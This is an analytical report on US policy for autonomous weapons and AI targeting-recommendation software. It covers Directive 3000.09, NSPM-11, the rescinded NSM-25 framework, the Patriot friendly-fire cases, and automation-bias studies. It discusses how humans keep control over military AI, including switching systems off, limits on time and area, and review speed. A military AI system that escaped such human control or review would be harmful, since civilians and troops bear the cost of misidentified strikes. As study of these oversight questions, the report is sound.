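Proving that a weapon meets a low error threshold takes many trials. To be 95% confident that it attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. A substantial change to the software could make them start again. In practice they would have to rely heavily on simulation, which the directive encourages, and the result would depend on how well the simulated enemy resembled the real one.

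### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on autonomous weapons. His successor Kathleen Hicks reissued it with the same structure. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, concluded that the new version revised the policy but did not radically change it.

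The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it appeared, referred to intervention "by a human operator". The 2023 definition omits the word "human", but software still cannot fill the role because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

The largest addition concerns AI, which hardly featured in weapons policy in 2012. AI in weapons must now be consistent with the five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Hicks also created the working group, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Before that, programme managers had no standing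 body to ask whether a weapon needed the review.

Other edits loosened the rules for the services. The 2012 policy exempted weapons that defend bases and platforms with people in them, and the 2023 text extended the exemption to weapons that protect drones. The change reflects how many uncrewed vehicles the services were buying. It also weakens the original reason for the exemption, since the loss of a drone is only financial.

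Hicks also dropped a rule about lost communications. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost its link could not go on to select targets that no authorised person had chosen. That rule would have directly settled the case of the jammed swarm. The 2023 text has a similar effect, though less directly, through the limits on time and area and the requirement that any weapon with an autonomous mode go to review.

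The 2012 waiver clause also barred the deputy secretary from waiving a weapon's legal review, an exception that the 2023 clause omits. The practical difference is probably small, because a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, requires the services to carry out legal reviews. But a lawyer now has to read the two paragraphs together to establish what the 2012 text stated directly.

### The dispute over "appropriate levels"

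The department deliberately left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined in the directive. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department holds that no single level suits every case, and that the right one can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare, the setting and even the function within one weapon. Human judgement means that people take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they must control it manually.

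A flexible rule lets officials ask for more human judgement where civilians are at risk. Under a fixed rule that a person must approve each shot, a ship under missile attack could be sunk, and the rule would protect hardly anyone because the targets are missiles over open water. In a crowded city the same rule might be too weak, because an operator could satisfy it by pressing a button every few seconds without looking at the evidence.

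Critics reply that no weapon can fail a standard that has no criteria. If the directive does not state how much an operator must know about a target, how long they must have to think or how many weapons one person may supervise, neither engineers nor auditors can determine whether a design complies. For example, if a software update raised the number of drones one operator supervises from five to 500, the supervision would become nominal at some point, but the directive does not help identify that point. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the department was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns they raise.

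The criticism is too sweeping, because the rules around the standard do set limits. A weapon that its operator cannot switch off, or cannot confine to an area, violates the directive however "appropriate" is defined. The criticism does hold for the amount of judgement required, which is the part most likely to shrink as software improves.

Vague legal standards can also work well if people apply them in public. Courts have given "reasonable care" a fairly definite meaning by deciding thousands of cases and explaining their decisions. The Pentagon has no equivalent body of public decisions. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. The reviewing officials may have developed a consistent idea of what is appropriate, but engineers and the public cannot learn it from their decisions.

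Many governments and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control" to the Pentagon's "appropriate" human judgement. A commander can exercise judgement before launch and have no influence afterwards, as with a munition that searches for radars for an hour beyond radio range. "Control" suggests that someone can still affect what the weapon does, or has at least restricted it so tightly that little is left to the weapon. But "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", so its supporters have to specify what it requires, for instance limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack.

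A Senate defence bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it also does not describe what that judgement would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Putting the phrase into law would make it harder for a defence secretary to remove, but would not make it easier to apply.

In September 2026, governments met in Geneva to work on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons that could become the basis for a treaty. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, according to the Post, which cited documents and three people familiar with the talks. They removed requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. The final version still treats human control and judgement as necessary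 for complying with the law of war.

Some of the deleted language resembles the Pentagon's own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to function as anticipated, and "reliable" is one of the five AI principles. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that the American team had come "prepared to defend U.S. military autonomy", according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Protecting that autonomy could explain why the United States removed language similar to its own policy, since it can rewrite its directive alone but would need other countries' agreement to change a treaty. The diplomats may also have been preparing for a looser directive. The deletions fit both explanations, and the State Department did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

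### NSPM-11 and the revision it ordered

Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers AI across the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Its policy section has four pillars.

*Adoption* means finding missions in which AI can help, removing unnecessary barriers and making the most advanced models available "without delay". *Adaptation* means adjusting commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and building custom systems where security or the mission rules that out. *Assurance* means that agencies must test their AI and make sure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no supplier can disable it. *Accountability* means that AI must not be used for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations.

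The memorandum does not mention human judgement over weapons. Its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that competitors show little regard for it. The accountability pillar deals with the rights of Americans rather than the use of force, so any safeguard relevant to a strike has to come from the assurance pillar, above all from the word "controllable".

The memorandum defines controllability as being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and, where needed, to take corrective action. Suppose a drone strikes a school bus that its software has labelled a launcher. Officers see the result on video, ground the other drones and have engineers repair the model by evening. The system was arguably controllable under this definition, because the officers monitored an outcome and took corrective action, even though nobody had a chance to prevent the strike. The definition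 can also be read more strictly, as requiring an operator to watch each attack and correct it in time, but the wording does not make that reading compulsory.

Trump told the Pentagon to make the directive consistent with the four pillars and to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". If the revised directive adds controllability to the existing standard, commanders would still exercise judgement before an attack and would have a clearer duty to monitor what follows. If controllability replaces the standard, the human role could shift to after the weapon has fired. The reference to the chain of command offers some protection, since the memorandum defines it as a succession of individuals. But a commander can exercise authority through a general order given days earlier, like the pre-approved authorities that the JADC2 strategy calls for.

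The Pentagon must also review the directive every year. More than a decade passed between the 2012 text and the 2023 reissue, during which image recognition went from a research topic to a standard military tool, so more frequent review is reasonable. But weapons take years to develop, so a programme could receive its first approval under one set of definitions and apply for its second under another. Yearly revision also lets the Pentagon loosen the rules in steps too small to attract much notice, or tighten them quickly after an accident.

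Observers disagreed about the memorandum as a whole. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described it as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, argued that the administration "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations gave a mixed verdict, crediting some parts and listing questions that Trump had left for Congress.

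The charge about guardrails is accurate for the rules issued under President Biden's memorandum NSM-25, but premature for Directive 3000.09. NSPM-11 immediately rescinded NSM-25, which covered the same subject, and its associated guidance. That guidance included a 2024 framework that forbade agencies to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The replacement policy was not due for 90 days. Rescinding the framework removed a written prohibition, but did not order anyone to replace the human with AI. Directive 3000.09 remains unchanged until the Pentagon issues a new version.

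Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum, worried that a hurried revision would put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what would reduce that risk if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The department could field weapons faster without weakening judgement by shortening the wait for a review and keeping the review's checklist unchanged. Compressed testing is harder to defend, because an operator's judgement is of little use if nobody knows how the weapon will behave.

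The 2023 directive does not cover a program that only recommends targets to an officer, unless the program is part of a weapon. Some proposals for the revision would widen this scope. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. A House Armed Services Committee provision would similarly extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Just Security's July article argued for a smaller change, updating the definitions rather than overhauling them.

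## Which rules cover AI that recommends targets but does not fire?

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, but much of the Department of Defense's targeting AI is in software such as Maven, which cannot fire anything. Software that informs or recommends a decision, which a person then makes, is called a decision-support system. The department has published no equivalent directive for these systems. Instead, they come under ethical principles, targeting procedures and policy on civilian harm. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the rule that dealt most directly with AI in planning a strike.

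### A strike without an autonomous weapon

Suppose software at a headquarters compares satellite images, intercepted calls and records of vehicle movements, and nominates a two-storey building as a militia command post. It ranks the building near the top of a list of 40 possible targets. An officer with engagement authority opens the entry, looks at the image and summary, and approves the strike after one minute. A pilot then drops an ordinary bomb that uses satellite signals to steer to fixed coordinates.

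A weapon counts as autonomous only if it can select and engage a target without further intervention by an operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of Directive 3000.09, defines selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The bomb does not do this, because it flies to whatever coordinates someone has entered. At most it is a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs no senior review.

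The software is a harder case because it picked one building out of a town, which looks very much like identifying a target for engagement. But it cannot engage the building, because no bomb falls unless the officer approves the strike and the pilot releases the weapon. The definition requires both abilities, so the software does not meet it. Treating the software, the aircraft and the bomb as one system gives the same result, because the officer and the pilot can still refuse. The directive sets no minimum time for their decision, so a one-second approval would not change the classification.

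Whether the directive applies depends partly on where the software is installed. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators", so the directive would apply to the same nomination software if it were part of an armed drone's control system. Testers would then have to try the software against an enemy who adapts, and the service that owned the drone would have to certify its operators' training. The directive imposes neither duty when the software runs at a headquarters, although a wrong label there could lead to the same mistaken strike.

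Witnesses raised a similar concern with Congress on 16 September 2026, saying that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Which rules apply instead

Several other rules apply to the strike on the building, in addition to the law of war.

| Rule | What it requires for this strike | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
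|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethical principles (2020) | Careful judgement, and software that people can audit, test and switch off | DoD personnel | Still part of Directive 3000.09; no public repeal for other AI |
| Responsible AI strategy (2022) | Plans for turning the principles into requirements, tests and training | DoD offices, as an aim | Still cited in Directive 3000.09, though newer guidance has other priorities |
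| Joint targeting doctrine and collateral damage procedures | Identifying the building and estimating harm to civilians | Commanders and their staffs | In use |
| Civilian harm instruction (2023) | Reducing the risk to civilians and investigating reports of harm | The whole department | Current in June 2026, with fewer staff to apply it |
| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | Training for people who use AI or approve its use | No one legally | A voluntary commitment |
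| NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | Tested software and trained, responsible staff for casualty estimates | National security agencies | Rescinded and replaced by NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026 |
| Policy on AI in national security systems, ordered by NSPM-11 | Unknown | National security agencies | Due on 3 September 2026; no public text |

### The ethical principles and the 2022 strategy

The five ethical principles cover the department's AI whether or not it is in a weapon. Three matter most for the building. Under "reliable", AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested for those uses. If developers had tested the software only on vehicles, using it to nominate buildings would conflict with this principle. Under "traceable", the relevant staff must adequately understand the technology and have auditable methods and data sources, so they should be able to find out which reports led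 to the nomination. Under "responsible", the officer remains responsible for using the software, however briefly she looked at its output.

The principles have less force for this software than for a weapon because they do not require anyone to approve the software before a headquarters starts using it. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon that had not been tested for its mission would fail the senior review. The principles would not require such a review before a headquarters adopted an untested program, although adopting it would violate one of them.

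The department issued the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway in June 2022 to make the principles more practical. The strategy assigned work on governance, testing, requirements and training to offices across the department. Directive 3000.09 builds on it by ordering two offices to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for AI in weapons, but for other software the strategy mainly sets goals.

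The department's priorities have since changed. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 associated responsible AI with models free of ideological "tuning" and of suppliers' limits on lawful military use. The strategy did not revoke the 2020 principles, but they may still change. The White House requires the department to bring all its relevant policies into line with NSPM-11 once the new guidance under that memorandum is out, and to review them every year. The memorandum's standards for AI overlap with "reliable" and "governable" but include no counterpart to "traceable". If officials rewrite the principles to match the memorandum, they could most easily drop the duty to make recommendations auditable.

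### Targeting procedures and civilian harm

Joint targeting doctrine applies to a target whether an analyst or a program nominated it. Commanders are expected to follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require something else. The Joint Chiefs' procedure for estimating collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property) is more specific. Under the public 2009 edition, staff identify the target and look for civilians or protected buildings that the weapon could affect. If they find any, they consider a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another direction of attack. If people would still be at risk, staff estimate the number of casualties, and if the estimate is high, a more senior commander makes the decision.

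This procedure can prevent considerable harm around a correctly identified target. It is much less effective when the target is misidentified, because the calculation starts from what the staff believe the target to be. If a supposed command post is really a block of flats, a precise estimate of blast damage to the house next door will not reveal the mistake. Software may also supply the count of people nearby, and the 2009 edition sets no accuracy standard for such software.

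On 21 December 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a broader policy, the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023). It grew out of an action plan he had released in August 2022, according to the Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023). The policy covers the conduct of operations and the investigation of alleged harm. It also applies to work with allies and non-state armed groups, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation, Response Instruction*. In the case of the building, the policy matters mainly before and after the officer's one-minute decision. Staff should already know who lives and works nearby, and someone should investigate any reports of civilian deaths.

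The instruction was still current on 9 June 2026, when the Department of War issued a memorandum, *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026), requiring officials to base public casualty figures on information consistent with the instruction. Congress also gave the policy a basis in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which makes it harder for a defence secretary to abandon the subject altogether.

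However, the department has fewer people to carry out the policy. In an annual report on its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Department of War (2026) said that staff and funding for civilian harm work "remained at reduced levels" at the end of fiscal 2025. A final decision on the programme's future scope was still pending. Some combatant commands had kept some of their own civilian harm staff. A headquarters can use software to nominate more buildings without hiring anyone, but it needs people to learn who is inside them. If nominations increase while civilian harm staff are cut, each building gets less of their attention, even though the written policy is unchanged.

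### The political declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. The State Department said the declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it includes the software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

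The declaration is closely relevant to the officer's position. Governments that endorse it agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits and to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They also agree that these systems should have well-defined uses, be rigorously tested, and be able to be switched off if they do not behave as intended.

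None of this is legally binding. A government can stop following the declaration without giving notice, and no inspector or court checks whether it has. In Geneva in September 2026, American diplomats helped delete a draft requirement that people review targets identified by AI. The declaration contains no such requirement, so the deletion does not contradict it, but it raises doubts about how much the declaration still influences American policy.

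### The memorandum Trump rescinded

President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. Its aims included safe AI development and the use of AI for national security, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. A framework published with the memorandum listed uses of AI that agencies had to avoid, and "high-impact" uses that they could adopt if they took precautions such as assessing the risks, testing the system in realistic conditions and training its operators.

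One entry on the prohibited list applied directly to strikes. Agencies could not use AI to estimate collateral damage or casualties before an attack, or to determine whether civilians were present, unless they tested the AI rigorously for that use and had trained people responsible for the estimates oversee it. The software in the example could have counted the people in the building, but only after tests of its ability to count people. Nominating the building as a command post was not on the prohibited list, but it could have counted as a high-impact use if the officer relied mainly on the software's output.

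The framework lasted about 19 months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justified the change by calling NSM-25 an "outdated document that burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". This describes the rule on casualty estimates poorly. The rule may have slowed adoption, but requiring software to be tested before a strike depends on it is not ideological, and NSPM-11 also calls for testing.

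*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments that two former officials wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations. Both were less critical of the new memorandum than most opponents of the change. Michael Horowitz, who once directed the Pentagon office that handles policy on autonomous weapons, saw more continuity than change because both presidents kept commanders accountable for how they use AI. But he doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, pointed out that the value of a standard is limited by the means of verifying it.

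Horowitz is right about the general principle, but the specific rules have changed more. An engineer could learn from the framework that a casualty-estimation tool needed testing and a responsible human supervisor. NSPM-11 requires testing of all AI but does not mention casualty estimates, so the engineer now has to wait for more detailed rules.

Those rules were due on 3 September 2026, in a policy on AI in national security systems that Trump ordered the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director to write. National security systems are the computer systems that the government uses for purposes such as intelligence and commanding forces. No such policy had appeared publicly by early December, but it may exist in restricted form, since the committee does not publish everything it issues. The White House's separate *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*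 describes the committee's structure, but its stated purpose is cybersecurity.

Under NSPM-11, the policy should match the rules for AI in civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require testing before use and human oversight for high-impact AI, so a close match would restore part of what the framework had required. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until early October to send the White House standard methods for testing national security AI. These methods could help a headquarters check nomination software, but a method alone does not require anyone to use it, nor does it set a passing score.

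### The proposal to treat the software as a weapon

In July 2026, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argued instead that the revised Directive 3000.09 should treat a kill chain run by software as a weapon system in its own right.

The argument starts from the directive's wording, which defines an autonomous weapon by what the system does and what role a person has, not by what the system is made of. A program should therefore not escape the definition merely because it has no wings or explosives.

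Bondar and Mande then argue that modern command software does what the test describes, because it combines sensor data, assigns targets and can determine when and what to strike. Their main example is Delta, Ukrainian battlefield software that takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, sound sensor data and reports that civilians send through chatbots. Ukraine flies about 400 types of drone and needs software to coordinate them. But a typical strike there still involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Bondar and Mande expect software to take over decisions across the whole kill chain "eventually", so this part of their argument is a forecast, although a reasonable one.

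They conclude from this that the decision to kill is moving into software, which a definition centred on drones and munitions would not cover. The existing text may be broader than they suggest, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon together with the related equipment it needs. A network that chose a building and launched a drone at it without anyone's approval would therefore probably already count as an autonomous weapon. Explicit wording would still help, because without it a contractor could argue that the drone only carries out instructions and the software only sends messages.

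The last premise of the argument for classifying targeting software as a weapon is that NSPM-11 supports the change. The memorandum treats AI as a stack of layers, from chips to applications, and requires AI systems to be controllable. But it also supports a less drastic solution, because if all military AI already has to be reliable and controllable, the department can write testing rules for targeting software without classifying it as a weapon.

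The proposed definition covers any "agent", in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Under this definition, the strike on the building would remain outside the directive because the officer approved it. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That description is much broader than their definition and would include the nomination software, so the department would have to choose between the two.

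They mainly aim to help the United States compete. They want it to own the coordinating software and experiment with autonomy immediately, and to study systematically where the software fails. They recommended that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group lead this work. The group's first budget was $225 million, and the request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion. Hegseth has since proposed the larger Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon was still setting up in December, as Vincent reported.

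### Would the definition cover too much?

One objection is that the change would classify ordinary planning tools as weapons. A weather forecast, a fuel calculator and a program that translates intercepted calls can all contribute to a strike. Under the broad description, each tool and every substantial update to it might have to meet the standards for a weapon. Maven's users include logistics staff who never deal with targets. Commanders might respond by keeping old software or by moving the work into spreadsheets, which nobody would test.

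This objection defeats the broad description but has little force against the formal definition, because a fuel calculator cannot select and engage anything. It also leaves room for the department to write a rule covering software that nominates targets, estimates civilian harm or matches weapons to targets, while exempting the rest of the same platform. A nomination error can send an aircraft to the wrong building, which is more serious than a fuel error that might make it turn back.

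The department could apply the existing rules for semi-autonomous weapons to software that recommends targets, which would then need testing and trained operators but no senior review. There would still be disputes about which software counts as recommending targets. For example, a language model that summarises reports may leave out the sentence that identifies a building as a school, and so influence the choice of target without recommending one. Just Security notes that it is unclear where the current definitions place AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, and calls for the revised directive to settle the question.

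### Does the law already bind the person who approves?

Another objection is that no gap exists, because the law of war applies to the strike whatever produced the recommendation. The officer cannot transfer her duties of distinction, precaution and proportionality to software. On this view, calling the software a weapon would add paperwork and might weaken her sense that the decision is hers.

The objection is right about legal responsibility, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave the software without testing rules. Pilots are also bound by the law of war, but the Pentagon still tests the missiles they fire, because even a careful pilot cannot correct a faulty guidance system in flight. Likewise, if the software mislabels one building in ten, an officer who sees only a summary and an image may have no way to find out.

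The law also judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If the software had a good reputation and the evidence on the screen looked sound, the officer might have acted lawfully even though the building was full of families. The developers may not have broken any rule either. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, call such a separation of legal from moral responsibility an "accountability gap". Testing rules would not settle who is to blame, but they would give the officer a known error rate before she decided, and give investigators a standard for judging the people who built and bought the software.

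## Can people judge a machine's recommendation at the speed of battle?

Testing can show an officer how often a targeting program is wrong in general, but she still has to decide whether it is wrong about the building on her screen. To make a real judgement, she needs information from outside the program and time to examine the evidence. She must also understand what kinds of mistakes the program makes and be free to reject its recommendation.

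Without these conditions, people are prone to automation bias, which leads them to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss something because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is an Army air defence system whose computer classifies objects on radar and can launch missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

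The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its IFF had lost power without warning the men on board. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

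A person was in the loop, but the crew was poorly placed to judge the computer's classification. They had little time, and they could not see the wider air picture because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world and were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. The crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms, and the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

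The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But the Army had set up Patriot for heavy missile attacks, and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights. Crews made only 11 launches, according to Breaking Defense, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft.

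The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. By then the Army had introduced safety measures intended to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, argued in *Patriot Wars* (CNAS, 2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The F/A-18 case supports him, because the crew had more formal control but still lacked the knowledge to use it.

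The 2003 Patriot case is still useful because the crew was in much the same position as an officer reading a label on Maven, though the case is old and the system's errors were not those of modern image recognition. Better crews could not have prevented every Patriot failure. *Machine Failing* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, describes an earlier accident in which the computer lost precision after running for a long time. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

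### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot air defence system with the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify a threat, recommend it to a person as a target, or fire by themselves unless someone stops them. The Army and Navy used these similar functions in opposite ways.

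Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics said the training relied on rote drills. Even so, in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty.

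The Navy's preference for human decisions has also failed. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to the CSET study, the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. They may have misread the display under stress, though some researchers attribute the error to algorithm aversion, or distrust of the machine. If the crew misread the display, teaching sailors to trust Aegis more would not prevent a similar error.

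The comparison is good evidence that an organisation's habits affect how people use a machine, but weaker evidence about which habit is safer, since a crew facing a ballistic missile may have no time for the Navy's method. The 1991 manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is not evidence of how the Vincennes's crew had trained.

### How false alarms survive a review

When real targets are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, as in the earlier missile launcher example. A larger example, also with invented numbers, shows how many of those false alarms remain after human review.

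Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It flags 95 of the real targets and 2% of the other 9,900 objects, or 198 false alarms. Reviewers therefore receive 293 proposals, about two-thirds of them wrong. The table shows what happens as reviewers get better at rejecting false alarms, assuming they keep all 95 real targets.

| False alarms rejected | False targets approved | Total approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
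|---|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 293 | 68% |
| 50% | 99 | 194 | 51% |
| 90% | About 20 | About 115 | 17% |
| 99% | About 2 | About 97 | 2% |

The software is the same in every row, and its maker could truthfully say that it handles 98% of harmless objects correctly. But the share of strikes aimed at the wrong thing would depend almost entirely on the reviewers.

Real reviewers would also reject some genuine targets, especially if commanders told them to be strict. However carefully they checked the 293 proposals, they would not find the five real targets that the software missed.

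### How much time a reviewer has

American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Georgia Tech (2026). If ten reviewers, again an invented number, had to check 1,000 proposed targets in a day without rest, they would have 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes per target. If each worked one eight-hour shift, they would have 4.8 minutes per target.

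Reviewers also spend time on proposals they reject. If they approve about 115 of every 293 proposals, as in the table's third row, they have to examine about 2,550 to approve 1,000. That leaves 5.6 minutes for each proposal if they work without rest, and less than two minutes if they work eight-hour shifts.

A few minutes may be enough to confirm a radar on open ground from a recent image, but not to find out who sleeps in a house, unless someone has already watched it. Analysts study many targets long before a war begins, so the time spent on final approval can understate the total scrutiny. Approval time is a better measure of scrutiny for targets that software found that same morning.

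*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that people will always make the final decisions and that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Both can be true, but the effect on human judgement depends on whether the headquarters gives its reviewers the saved time or uses it to process more targets.

### Whether people trust machines too much

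*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shapes of their wings and tails. They then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After answering, in most rounds, they received advice supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

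People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Reliance on AI therefore seems to rise with a little familiarity and fall with greater knowledge. But many participants had good reason to take advice, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing.

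Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the image, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, the researchers' adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

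They also reported that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concluded that aversion was more common than automation bias. This finding is doubtful. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 easier rounds with advice. The analysis contains 516 trials, so it appears to include cadets who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it and who therefore rejected no advice.

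The lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, although the cadets took the test three years after the public and had volunteered for it. They were also better at recognising the aircraft, a difference the researchers tried to adjust for statistically.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found the opposite of automation bias among Israeli personnel. The researchers built a replica of a real military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, according to Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. The gap was widest when the strike would cause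 heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

This is strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. It does not show that they can tell good recommendations from bad ones, because someone can be wary of every AI proposal and still approve the wrong ones. Shereshevsky also urges caution about a single study.

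In a 2024 Australian experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short videos and asked them whether to shoot the person who appeared (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Some videos carried labels imitating AI software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. However, the researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see for themselves whether the person held a rifle or a camera. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

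*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which random advice from a robot made participants about 20% less accurate at telling enemies from civilian allies. Participants were less willing to change their minds after judging someone a civilian ally than after judging someone an enemy, which offers civilians some protection.

These results conflict less than they seem to. People resist a machine's recommendation more easily when they can check it with their own eyes and know that it may be wrong. An officer at a headquarters often cannot check it this way, because she sees a summary of sources that the software has already combined.

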